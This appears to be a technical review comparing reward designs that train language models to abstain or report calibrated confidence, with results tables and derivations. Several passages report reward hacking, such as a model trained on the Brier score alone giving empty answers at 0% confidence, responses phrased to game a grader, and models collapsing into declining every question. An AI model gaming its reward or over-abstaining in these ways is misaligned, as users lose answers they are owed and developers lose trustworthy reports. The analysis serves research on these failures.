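KARL, Gao and colleagues' proposed method, repeats the check throughout training. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question (eight in their main runs), so the check needs no extra sampling. The reward for each response depends on the whole group.

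| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one response is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No response is right | – | +1 | −1 |

In a group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the ternary reward gives each abstention an advantage of +0.54, so training makes abstaining more likely. Training makes it less likely under KARL's reward, which gives each abstention an advantage of −0.38.

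If the group has five wrong answers and three abstentions instead, each abstention has an advantage of +1.29 under both rewards, because dividing by the spread cancels the extra point that KARL gives. KARL's reward therefore does not reduce the push towards abstaining that Gao and colleagues' pilot study had traced to such groups early in training.

They therefore train the model in two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use KARL's reward and the other half use a binary reward, under which a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect. This lets the model improve its answers while still practising abstention. The second stage uses KARL's reward on every question to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

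The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions.

| Training | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Points per 100 questions at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| KARL's reward from the start | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
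| KARL with a purely binary first stage | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 11.0 |

KARL recovers some of the right answers that the ternary reward loses, but the binary reward still produces the most right answers. KARL answers more questions than the ternary model, and about 60% of the extra answers are right, so it scores higher when λ is below 1.5. The binary model answers even more questions than KARL, but only a third of those extra answers are right, so it scores higher than KARL only when λ is below about 0.5.

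Gao and colleagues compared these rewards on two models and four test sets. At λ = 1, KARL beats the ternary reward in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, where KARL scores 2.1 points per 100 questions and the ternary reward scores 6.8. Gao and colleagues still rank KARL far ahead there because they use the Rely score. Its bonus for abstaining is largest when a model declines half of the questions, and the KARL model declined 49.5%.

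The first stage seems to matter more than the new reward. Without the first stage, KARL scores slightly below the plain ternary reward. The ablations don't include a ternary reward with the same first stage, so they can't show how much KARL's reward contributes.

### Learning to answer before learning to abstain

A warm-up on accuracy alone can end abstention for good, as KARL's purely binary first stage did.

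*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by preserving a small amount of abstention. The method trains search agents and gives half a point for "I don't know" only if no response in the group is right. Early in training, it gives this reward only while abstentions are below 5% of responses. Once accuracy on a validation set stops improving, it gives the reward on every question where no response is right, except those where the agent's answers still vary widely. With Qwen2.5-14B, the abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% in the first 60 steps and later rose above 25%.

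Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method from a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-3B. The figures are averages over four test sets, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Training | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 45.1 | 0 | 54.9 |
| BAPO | 44.8 | 16.8 | 38.4 |
| Payment whenever no response is right, from the start | 37.8 | 35.2 | 27.0 |
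| Half a point for every abstention | 30.6 | 53.1 | 16.3 |

BAPO turned about 16 points of wrong answers into abstentions and lost almost no right answers. Without the controls on when to reward abstention, the agent lost seven points of right answers, even though it got no reward for abstaining when another response in the group had answered the question correctly.

Liu and colleagues describe the last two agents as exploiting the reward. At λ = 1, however, those agents score 10.8 and 14.3 points per 100 questions, while BAPO scores 6.4. A reward of one point for a right answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer sets the answering threshold at 50%, so by that rule the agent that abstained most did best. BAPO scores highest of the three when λ is below about 0.6.

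Liu and colleagues also took the questions that BAPO's agents declined to answer and gave them to agents trained only for accuracy. The 7B accuracy-trained agent failed all five tries on 76.7% of them. Most of the abstentions were therefore sensible at λ = 1, although the test used a different agent from the one that had abstained.

### TIAR's sliding reward

KARL treats a question that the model gets right once in eight tries the same as one it gets right every time. TIAR uses the success rate instead. Let p be the share of attempts in the group that are right, leaving out abstentions. With rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, abstaining avoids an average loss of 1 − p and gives up an average gain of p. The difference is

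(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

This is the reward for abstaining. It is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

*TIAR* argues that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult because it always gives 0 for abstaining. But the average reward for an attempt is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of answering correctly, so it already depends on difficulty. The new reward gives 1 − 2p for abstaining. This doubles the difference between the average rewards for abstaining and attempting, but abstaining is still better only when p is below 50%.

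Putting this value directly into the reward causes a problem because GRPO scores each response relative to its group. In the group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, p is 0.2, so each abstention gets 0.6 instead of 0. This raises the group's average from −0.375 to −0.15 and its spread from 0.70 to 0.86, which lowers the right answer's score relative to the group.

| Response | Advantage, ternary reward | Advantage, 1 − 2p in the reward | Advantage, TIAR |
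|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.98 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| Abstaining | +0.54 | +0.87 | +1.14 |

TIAR avoids this by calculating the advantages from the ternary reward first and then adding 1 − 2p only to the abstentions, so the right answer keeps its advantage of +1.98. This protects right answers only partly, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, and a stronger push towards abstaining also takes probability away from right answers.

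In tests on *AbstentionBench*, putting 1 − 2p into the reward lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points compared with the ternary reward. TIAR kept accuracy almost unchanged, but its gains in abstention were modest. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall) than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. If the two methods were equally good and never tied, TIAR would win at least 17 of 31 independent comparisons about 36% of the time.

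Each result also comes from a single training run. The researchers tried adding 0.3, 0.5 or 1 times the adjustment. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, accuracy fell from 54% with no adjustment to 37% at 0.3, but was 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. *TIAR* attributes the drop to a weak adjustment destabilising training. Since the settings on either side worked, I think an unlucky run is at least as likely. If one run can lose 17 points by chance, a difference of a point or two is little evidence that one method is better than another.

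*AbstentionBench* is also a poor test of over-abstention, because it scores abstentions by whether the question has a good answer, not by whether the model could have given that answer.

### How sampled success moves the threshold

A model may get a single sampled answer right by luck. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) sampled ten answers to each NaturalQuestions test question from Qwen2.5-3B. The model got at least one right on 55% of the questions, including 25% of all questions where it got only one to four right. A rule that needs only one right answer in ten would therefore count as known many questions that the model usually gets wrong. *REIN* (2026), which uses the same kind of rule as KARL, acknowledges that the estimated boundary of a model's knowledge depends on the group size and the sampling settings.

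Such a rule changes the threshold the developer chose. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. Under the ternary reward, an attempt loses 0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. Now suppose it trains with KARL's reward in groups of eight, and the other seven responses are all attempts. The chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%. An abstention then earns −1 in 92% of groups and +1 in the other 8%, an average of −0.84. An attempt still averages −0.4, so the model should now answer.

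More generally, if a group has G responses and the other G − 1 all attempt an answer, attempting and abstaining have the same expected reward when p = (1 − p)^(G−1).

| Responses per group | Break-even chance of being right | Equivalent error penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 13% | 0.15 |

The group size thus acts as a hidden penalty for errors, although developers may choose it for other reasons, such as computing cost. The break-even point also moves during training. For groups of eight, it rises to about 30% once the model abstains half the time, because a group with fewer attempts is less likely to contain a right answer.

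Gao and colleagues' results only partly fit this calculation. With four responses per group, their Llama model declined 56.8% of questions and answered 32.2% correctly. With eight, it declined 40.6% and answered 42.7% correctly. They say this is because small groups often miss questions the model can answer. But sixteen responses gave about the same result as eight, whereas the calculation predicts more guessing.

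Training data can also push KARL towards guessing. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that the starting model got right about 90% of the time, almost every group contained a right answer, so the model was hardly ever rewarded for abstaining. It then declined 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions that the starting model got right about 10% of the time gave nearly the same result as the standard mix.

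TIAR's estimate is noisy but not biased in this way. If a group contains a single attempt, p can only be 0 or 1, so the adjustment is at one of its two extremes. These errors average out over many groups because the adjustment is proportional to the success rate. The threshold stays at 50%, which suits only an error penalty of 1. For a penalty of λ, the same derivation gives an adjustment of λ(1 − p) − p.

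Some extra rewards leave the threshold unchanged. Yang and colleagues give their search agents a bonus for finding relevant documents, whether the agent then answers or abstains. The bonus adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect which has the higher expected reward.

These methods also depend on how the grader recognises an abstention. When Gao and colleagues used a language model to grade responses as right, wrong or abstaining, training produced ambiguous responses that could be graded as right if they contained the answer and as abstaining if they didn't. The researchers now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and send only the remaining responses to the grading model.

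### Charging for help instead

A model that can search can look up an answer instead of guessing or giving up. Gul and colleagues train a model to answer from memory or search, and reduce the reward for a right answer if the model searched more than it needed to. To get abstentions, they take the search tool away and count any request to search as "I don't know". With this method, developers don't have to work out beforehand which questions the model can answer from memory.

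The best policy is to answer from memory only if that earns more on average than searching. Suppose a right answer earns 1 from memory and 0.5 after a search, and searching leads to a right answer 80% of the time. Searching then earns 0.4 on average, so the model should answer from memory if its chance of being right is above 40%. With a perfect search tool the threshold would be 50%. This threshold makes sense for deciding when to search, but it is an odd rule for deciding when to abstain, because it depends on the quality of a search tool the model no longer has.

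The method did about as well as training designed for abstention. Without a search tool, Qwen2.5-3B trained with the method's strictest penalty got 20.9% of NaturalQuestions right and about 15.5% wrong, and declined the rest. Preference training with labels for known and unknown questions gave 22.3% right and about 17.4% wrong. At λ = 1, both score roughly 5 points per 100 questions. When the model trained with the penalty could search, it got 56.4% right, so many of its abstentions became correct answers.

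In the same study, the model trained with the ternary reward declined every question on all three datasets within 25 training steps. Gul and colleagues graded its answers by exact text matching, as Wei and colleagues had in their run that collapsed. Judging by the ten samples per question, a model that attempted only the questions it usually gets right would have answered about 23% of all questions correctly and 4% incorrectly, for a score of about 19. That estimate is somewhat optimistic because it uses the same samples to choose the questions and to score them.

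Penalising searches can also produce either extreme. With a milder penalty, the model searched on almost every NaturalQuestions question, which amounts to abstaining on almost all of them when the search tool is removed. With harsher penalties, the model stopped searching in some runs on other datasets and guessed every time. Gul and colleagues prevented the second extreme with a warm-up on 1,000 examples per dataset, each with a randomly chosen number of searches. These examples ensured that the model tried both searching and answering directly, but didn't teach it when to search.

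The warm-up was not enough when Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with a helper that always returned the right answer. In every run, the model was asking for help on every question within 50 steps. They attribute this to poor exploration, and argue that the best policy would still answer known questions from memory. A simpler cause may be their reward formula, which penalises a response only for asking for help more often than the correct response in its group that asked least. If every response asks once, none is penalised, and the model earns the full reward on every question. A fixed penalty for each request would still apply when the whole group asks, and would give the model a reason to answer from memory when it can.

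## Does asking for a confidence figure work better than rewarding abstention?

Asking for a confidence figure makes abstention easier to adjust and check, but in a direct comparison on maths problems, models trained to abstain scored higher once errors carried a penalty. A model asked for a confidence figure must answer every question and report its confidence, such as 70%. The developer sets a threshold when the model goes into use, and the system shows only answers whose reported confidence reaches it. At an error penalty λ of 1, the threshold is 50%, so the user sees an answer reported at 70% confidence. At λ = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the user sees "I don't know" instead.

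This works only if the reports are accurate, so developers need a training score that makes the honest number the best one to give.

### Why an honest report scores best

Reported confidence is usually graded with the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by reporting 0.7.

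| Reported confidence | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If p is the true chance of being right and q is the reported confidence, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The report affects only the last term, so the average is lowest when q = p. A score that is best on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance is called a proper scoring rule.

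The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the gap between q and y, the average in this example would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the model reports 100%. Training would then teach the model to overstate its confidence.

### Training models to report confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

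y − (q − y)².

A right answer with 100% confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with 100% confidence scores -1, and a wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. Another copy of the model was trained on maths problems.

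Calibration error is the average gap between reported confidence and the share of answers that were right, with answers grouped by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the reported confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Abstention depends heavily on AUROC. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence on every question has no calibration error, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

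| Training data | Test data | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Binary | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | | RLCR | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Binary | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other sets | Binary | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
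| | | RLCR | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and barely changed accuracy. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an MIT EECS news article, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%. That matches the HotpotQA result, but on unfamiliar tasks the error fell by only about half. On those tasks, the model's confidence levels for contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%.

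RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Having the binary-trained model write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also trained a model that earned half a point for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61. This shows that rewarding abstention is a poor way to teach numerical confidence. The test ruled out abstention, so it doesn't show which model would have decided better when to abstain.

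*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score instead. If the model states confidence q, it earns log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it punishes overconfidence more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer loses 2.3 points at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The paper limits how close q can come to 0 or 1 to keep the loss finite.

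The model writes its answer first, and training changes only how it chooses the confidence figure that follows. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the training cut the calibration error of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. AUROC was 0.66 on medical questions and 0.64 on common-sense questions, and calibration error on the common-sense questions did not improve.

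The confidence scale also limits which thresholds a developer can use. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so it can't express 95%. At λ = 20, where the threshold is 95.2%, the system could show only answers the model rated 10.

### How a model can gain by answering worse

Keeping the answer fixed during training also prevents the model from raising its reward by giving worse answers. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score alone, and training can change both the answer and the reported confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, it loses p(1 − p) points on average. That is 0.25 points at a 50% chance of being right, 0.21 at 30% and 0.09 at 10%. Below 50%, the model therefore gains by making its answers worse, provided it lowers its reported confidence to match. It loses nothing if it gives an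 answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0%, whereas an honest attempt with a 90% chance of being right still loses 0.09 points on average.

Damani and colleagues further trained the binary-trained model, which got 63% of HotpotQA questions right, on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. For a user, this is the same as a model that always says "I don't know".

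The remedy is to reward correctness too. If a right answer earns α points and the model reports honestly, its average reward is

αp − p(1 − p) = p² + (α − 1)p.

| Chance of being right | Calibration only (α = 0) | Equal weights, as in RLCR (α = 1) | Double weight on correctness (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
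| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

The reward changes with p at a rate of 2p + α − 1. With α = 0, this rate is negative when p is below 50%, so a better chance of being right lowers the reward, which is the loophole. Damani and colleagues prove that with α = 1 a better answer always gets a higher reward, but the incentive is very weak on hard questions. Going from no chance to a 10% chance of being right raises the reward by only a hundredth of a point.

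Che and colleagues show that α, the weight on correctness, must exceed 1 for a right answer to earn more than a wrong one at every confidence level. If α is 1 and the model reports 0% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. The model then has no reason to improve its answer unless it also reports higher confidence. With α = 2, the right answer still earns a point. The accuracy of Damani and colleagues' models suggests that equal weights (α = 1) can work in practice, at least on questions that the model often gets right.

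The problem is worse with the logarithmic score. With α = 1, the average reward for an honest report falls as the chance of being right rises from zero to about 27%. A larger α shrinks this range but can't eliminate it unless developers cap the score. Damani and colleagues showed the effect with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. A model trained with the logarithmic score gave invalid answers almost every time and got nothing right, while one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score avoided this failure and reached 59.5% accuracy.

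### Does a confidence report prevent collapse?

In Che and colleagues' theory of collapse, the reward signal and the KL anchor both fade as a model approaches total abstention. The Brier score, by contrast, still gives the model a reason to raise its reported confidence when that confidence is too low. The gradient of the expected score is 2(p − q), where p is the model's chance of being right and q is the confidence it reports. For a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the incentive to report higher confidence is therefore strongest when it reports 0%.

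A proper scoring rule isn't enough by itself. In a simulation, Che and colleagues flattened the Brier score below the answering threshold, so every confidence report below it earned the same score. This brought back the region without a training signal, and the resulting decisions were never better than with the full Brier score.

They then trained the Qwen2.5 models on the same mix of hard and easy questions on which the models had stopped answering under the ternary reward. This time the models had to answer every question. They set α to 2 and the threshold to 82%. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

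These results show that the method avoided collapse. They are weaker evidence that it taught the models to tell good answers from bad ones, since a model that always reported 100% confidence would also have full coverage. The final Brier scores were 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger, compared with about 0.21 and 0.06 if each had reported its average accuracy on every question. If the accuracy and Brier scores come from the same questions, the models' confidence figures did little to distinguish one question from another.

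The models also never stated their confidence in words. Che and colleagues instead read it with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to convert the model's internal state after reading the question into a number. One of their caveats suggests that written reports could still get stuck at low confidence. A model that writes its confidence samples the words "0%" or "90%", just as it samples whether to abstain. If it almost always writes "0%", training will rarely produce a higher report to reinforce. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident.

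### Training for every penalty at once

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in each question would also let one model serve users with different needs. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model directly to adapt to a stated penalty. For each maths problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

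The trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct abstained about equally often whatever value of t the prompt stated. Even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, it declined too many problems and often got fewer right than a model trained with a binary reward. Mohamadi and colleagues' model, trained on stated penalties from 0 to 10, also responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

Wu and colleagues blame noisy training, but the choice of thresholds may have made the problem worse. If a model ignores the stated threshold t, its expected penalty for a wrong answer is the average of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1. That average is infinite because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so the safest response for such a model is to abstain on every problem.

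Their alternative removes the threshold from the prompt. The model answers and reports q, and the training program works out what it would have earned at every threshold. On a rescaled version of the ternary reward, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The answer counts at every threshold up to q, and the model counts as abstaining at every threshold above q. Averaging over all thresholds gives

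2qy − q²,

which is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR can therefore be understood as training on all ternary rewards at once. This also explains why it has no loophole for bad answers. A better answer can't lower the best available score at any single threshold, so it can't lower the average.

With this reward, Wu and colleagues' model got 39.5% of the 100 problems in BeyondAIME right, compared with 36.1% for the binary-trained model. AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. They also checked for over-abstention by grading the answers the threshold withheld. At a threshold of 80%, for example, fewer than 80% of the withheld answers should be right. The model nearly passed this test across the thresholds. Several larger models that they had only prompted for confidence withheld too many right answers at low thresholds.

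The same model, trained only on maths, did much worse on the factual questions of SimpleQA, getting 5.8% of them right. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it chose correctly between showing and withholding its answer 54% of the time, whereas withholding every answer would have been correct 94% of the time. A system using its confidence reports would therefore have shown users many wrong answers. AUROC did still rise from 0.56 to 0.70, in line with Wu and colleagues' description of calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects.

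### Where training to abstain did better

If the confidence reports are perfectly accurate, applying a threshold to them gives the same decisions as the best policy for a ternary reward. Mohamadi and colleagues tested how close the two come in practice. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder MATH problems with an RLCR-style reward, then applied the threshold for each of five penalties and compared the results with those of the model they had trained to abstain under that penalty. In the three percentage columns, the first figure is for the confidence model and the second for the model trained to abstain.

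| λ | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld or declined (%) | Lead for abstention training, points per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 / 88.5 | 11.3 / 11.4 | 0 / 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 87.6 | 7.4 / 6.3 | 5.3 / 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 85.8 | 5.8 / 6.1 | 13.2 / 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 81.8 | 5.8 / 5.2 | 13.3 / 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 62.9 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 54.7 / 34.4 | 18.6 |

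At λ = 10 the confidence model over-abstained. Raising its threshold from 83% to 91% made it withhold another 41% of its answers, and about 92% of those were right, slightly above the new threshold. With the 83% threshold it would have scored about 6 points more per 100 problems, but still far less than the model trained to abstain.

Even on its own, the specialist trained at λ = 2 would have roughly tied with the confidence model at λ = 1 and beaten it at 2, 5 and 10, with no adjustment. Comparing one confidence model with five specialists is therefore less unfair than it may look. The ability to change the threshold helped little here, except when errors carried no penalty.

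Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the confidence model's task is harder because it must learn an accurate number for every problem, while the decision to answer depends only on which side of the threshold the problem is on. The Brier score also gives little weight to the errors that matter most at a high penalty. If the model has a 95% chance of being right but reports 85%, the mistake adds only 0.01 to its Brier score. At λ = 10, however, the same mistake causes the system to withhold an answer worth 0.45 points on average.

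Developers could put more weight on high thresholds. Wu and colleagues tried a version that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds, more than the Brier version did, but its AUROC was lower (0.89 compared with 0.96). They did not compare either version with models trained to abstain at a fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues' result also comes from one model and one set of problems, so a better confidence reward might close the gap.

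### What a stated confidence measures

Setting a threshold on reported confidence assumes that the number tracks the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that another step would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

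The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. The probabilities the models assigned to the text of their answers showed no such gap.

A model's stated confidence can predict its choice to abstain better than it predicts correctness, even when it is a genuine but imprecise estimate of correctness, because the model may simply abstain whenever its confidence is low. To test for this, Kumaran took the four models that don't reason before answering and removed the part of their stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49 (about chance). Part of the stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a readiness to stand by the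 answer that is unrelated to whether it is right.

Evidence from inside the model supports this. In Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, a linear probe applied just after the answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, but only about 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Changing the model's internal state along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained.

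None of this evidence came from models trained with RLCR or a similar reward, so it counts only against asking an ordinary model for a number. *Rewarding Doubt* shows that training can make confidence reports much more informative about correctness, with an AUROC of 0.86. No one has tested whether training also removes the part of the reports that tracks commitment. If it doesn't, a model that abstains too much could carry that habit into its confidence reports, and the threshold would reproduce it.

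Developers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model for it. Wu and colleagues tried using the critic, a network that learns to predict the reward during some kinds of reinforcement learning. The critic's calibration error on BeyondAIME was about a third that of the model's written confidence reports, but on SimpleQA it was higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.46.

### What changes when the threshold moves to deployment

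A confidence threshold can cause just as much over-abstention as a training reward. The system withholds correct answers if the threshold is too high or the model's reported confidence is too low. At λ = 10, for example, it withheld correct answers to about 46% of the MATH problems. With a threshold, however, developers can see the mistake and undo it.

If a model always answers and the system withholds answers below a confidence threshold, developers can still see what was withheld. They can grade those answers against known solutions and compare the share that were right with the threshold, as Wu and colleagues did. With a model trained to abstain, they have to force it to answer before they can grade what it would have said. If too many withheld answers turn out to be right, developers can fix the problem at once by lowering the threshold. A model that has stopped answering needs more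 training and may not recover.

The model also keeps practising hard questions that a ternary reward might have taught it to decline too early, because a right answer always earns some reward as long as α exceeds 1.

A confidence figure also lets one model serve people with different needs. A hospital and a quiz app could set different thresholds, or the system could show the answer with its confidence and let the user decide. Wu and colleagues also trained a version that rates each step of a maths solution, so that the system can highlight doubtful steps instead of withholding the whole solution. Training raised its AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct.

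Asking for a confidence figure also has drawbacks. The model has to work out an answer even when the system will discard it, which wastes computing time on hard questions. It also still produces wrong answers, and if the system shows these with a low confidence figure, users may ignore the figure and rely on the answer.

Some errors in a model's reported confidence are easy to correct. If answers reported at 85% confidence are right 95% of the time, the developer can lower the threshold for answering without retraining the model. But the correction may not hold for another subject, and it can't help if the model reports 85% both for questions it nearly always gets right and for questions it gets right half the time. Any threshold then either withholds the reliable answers or lets the unreliable ones through.
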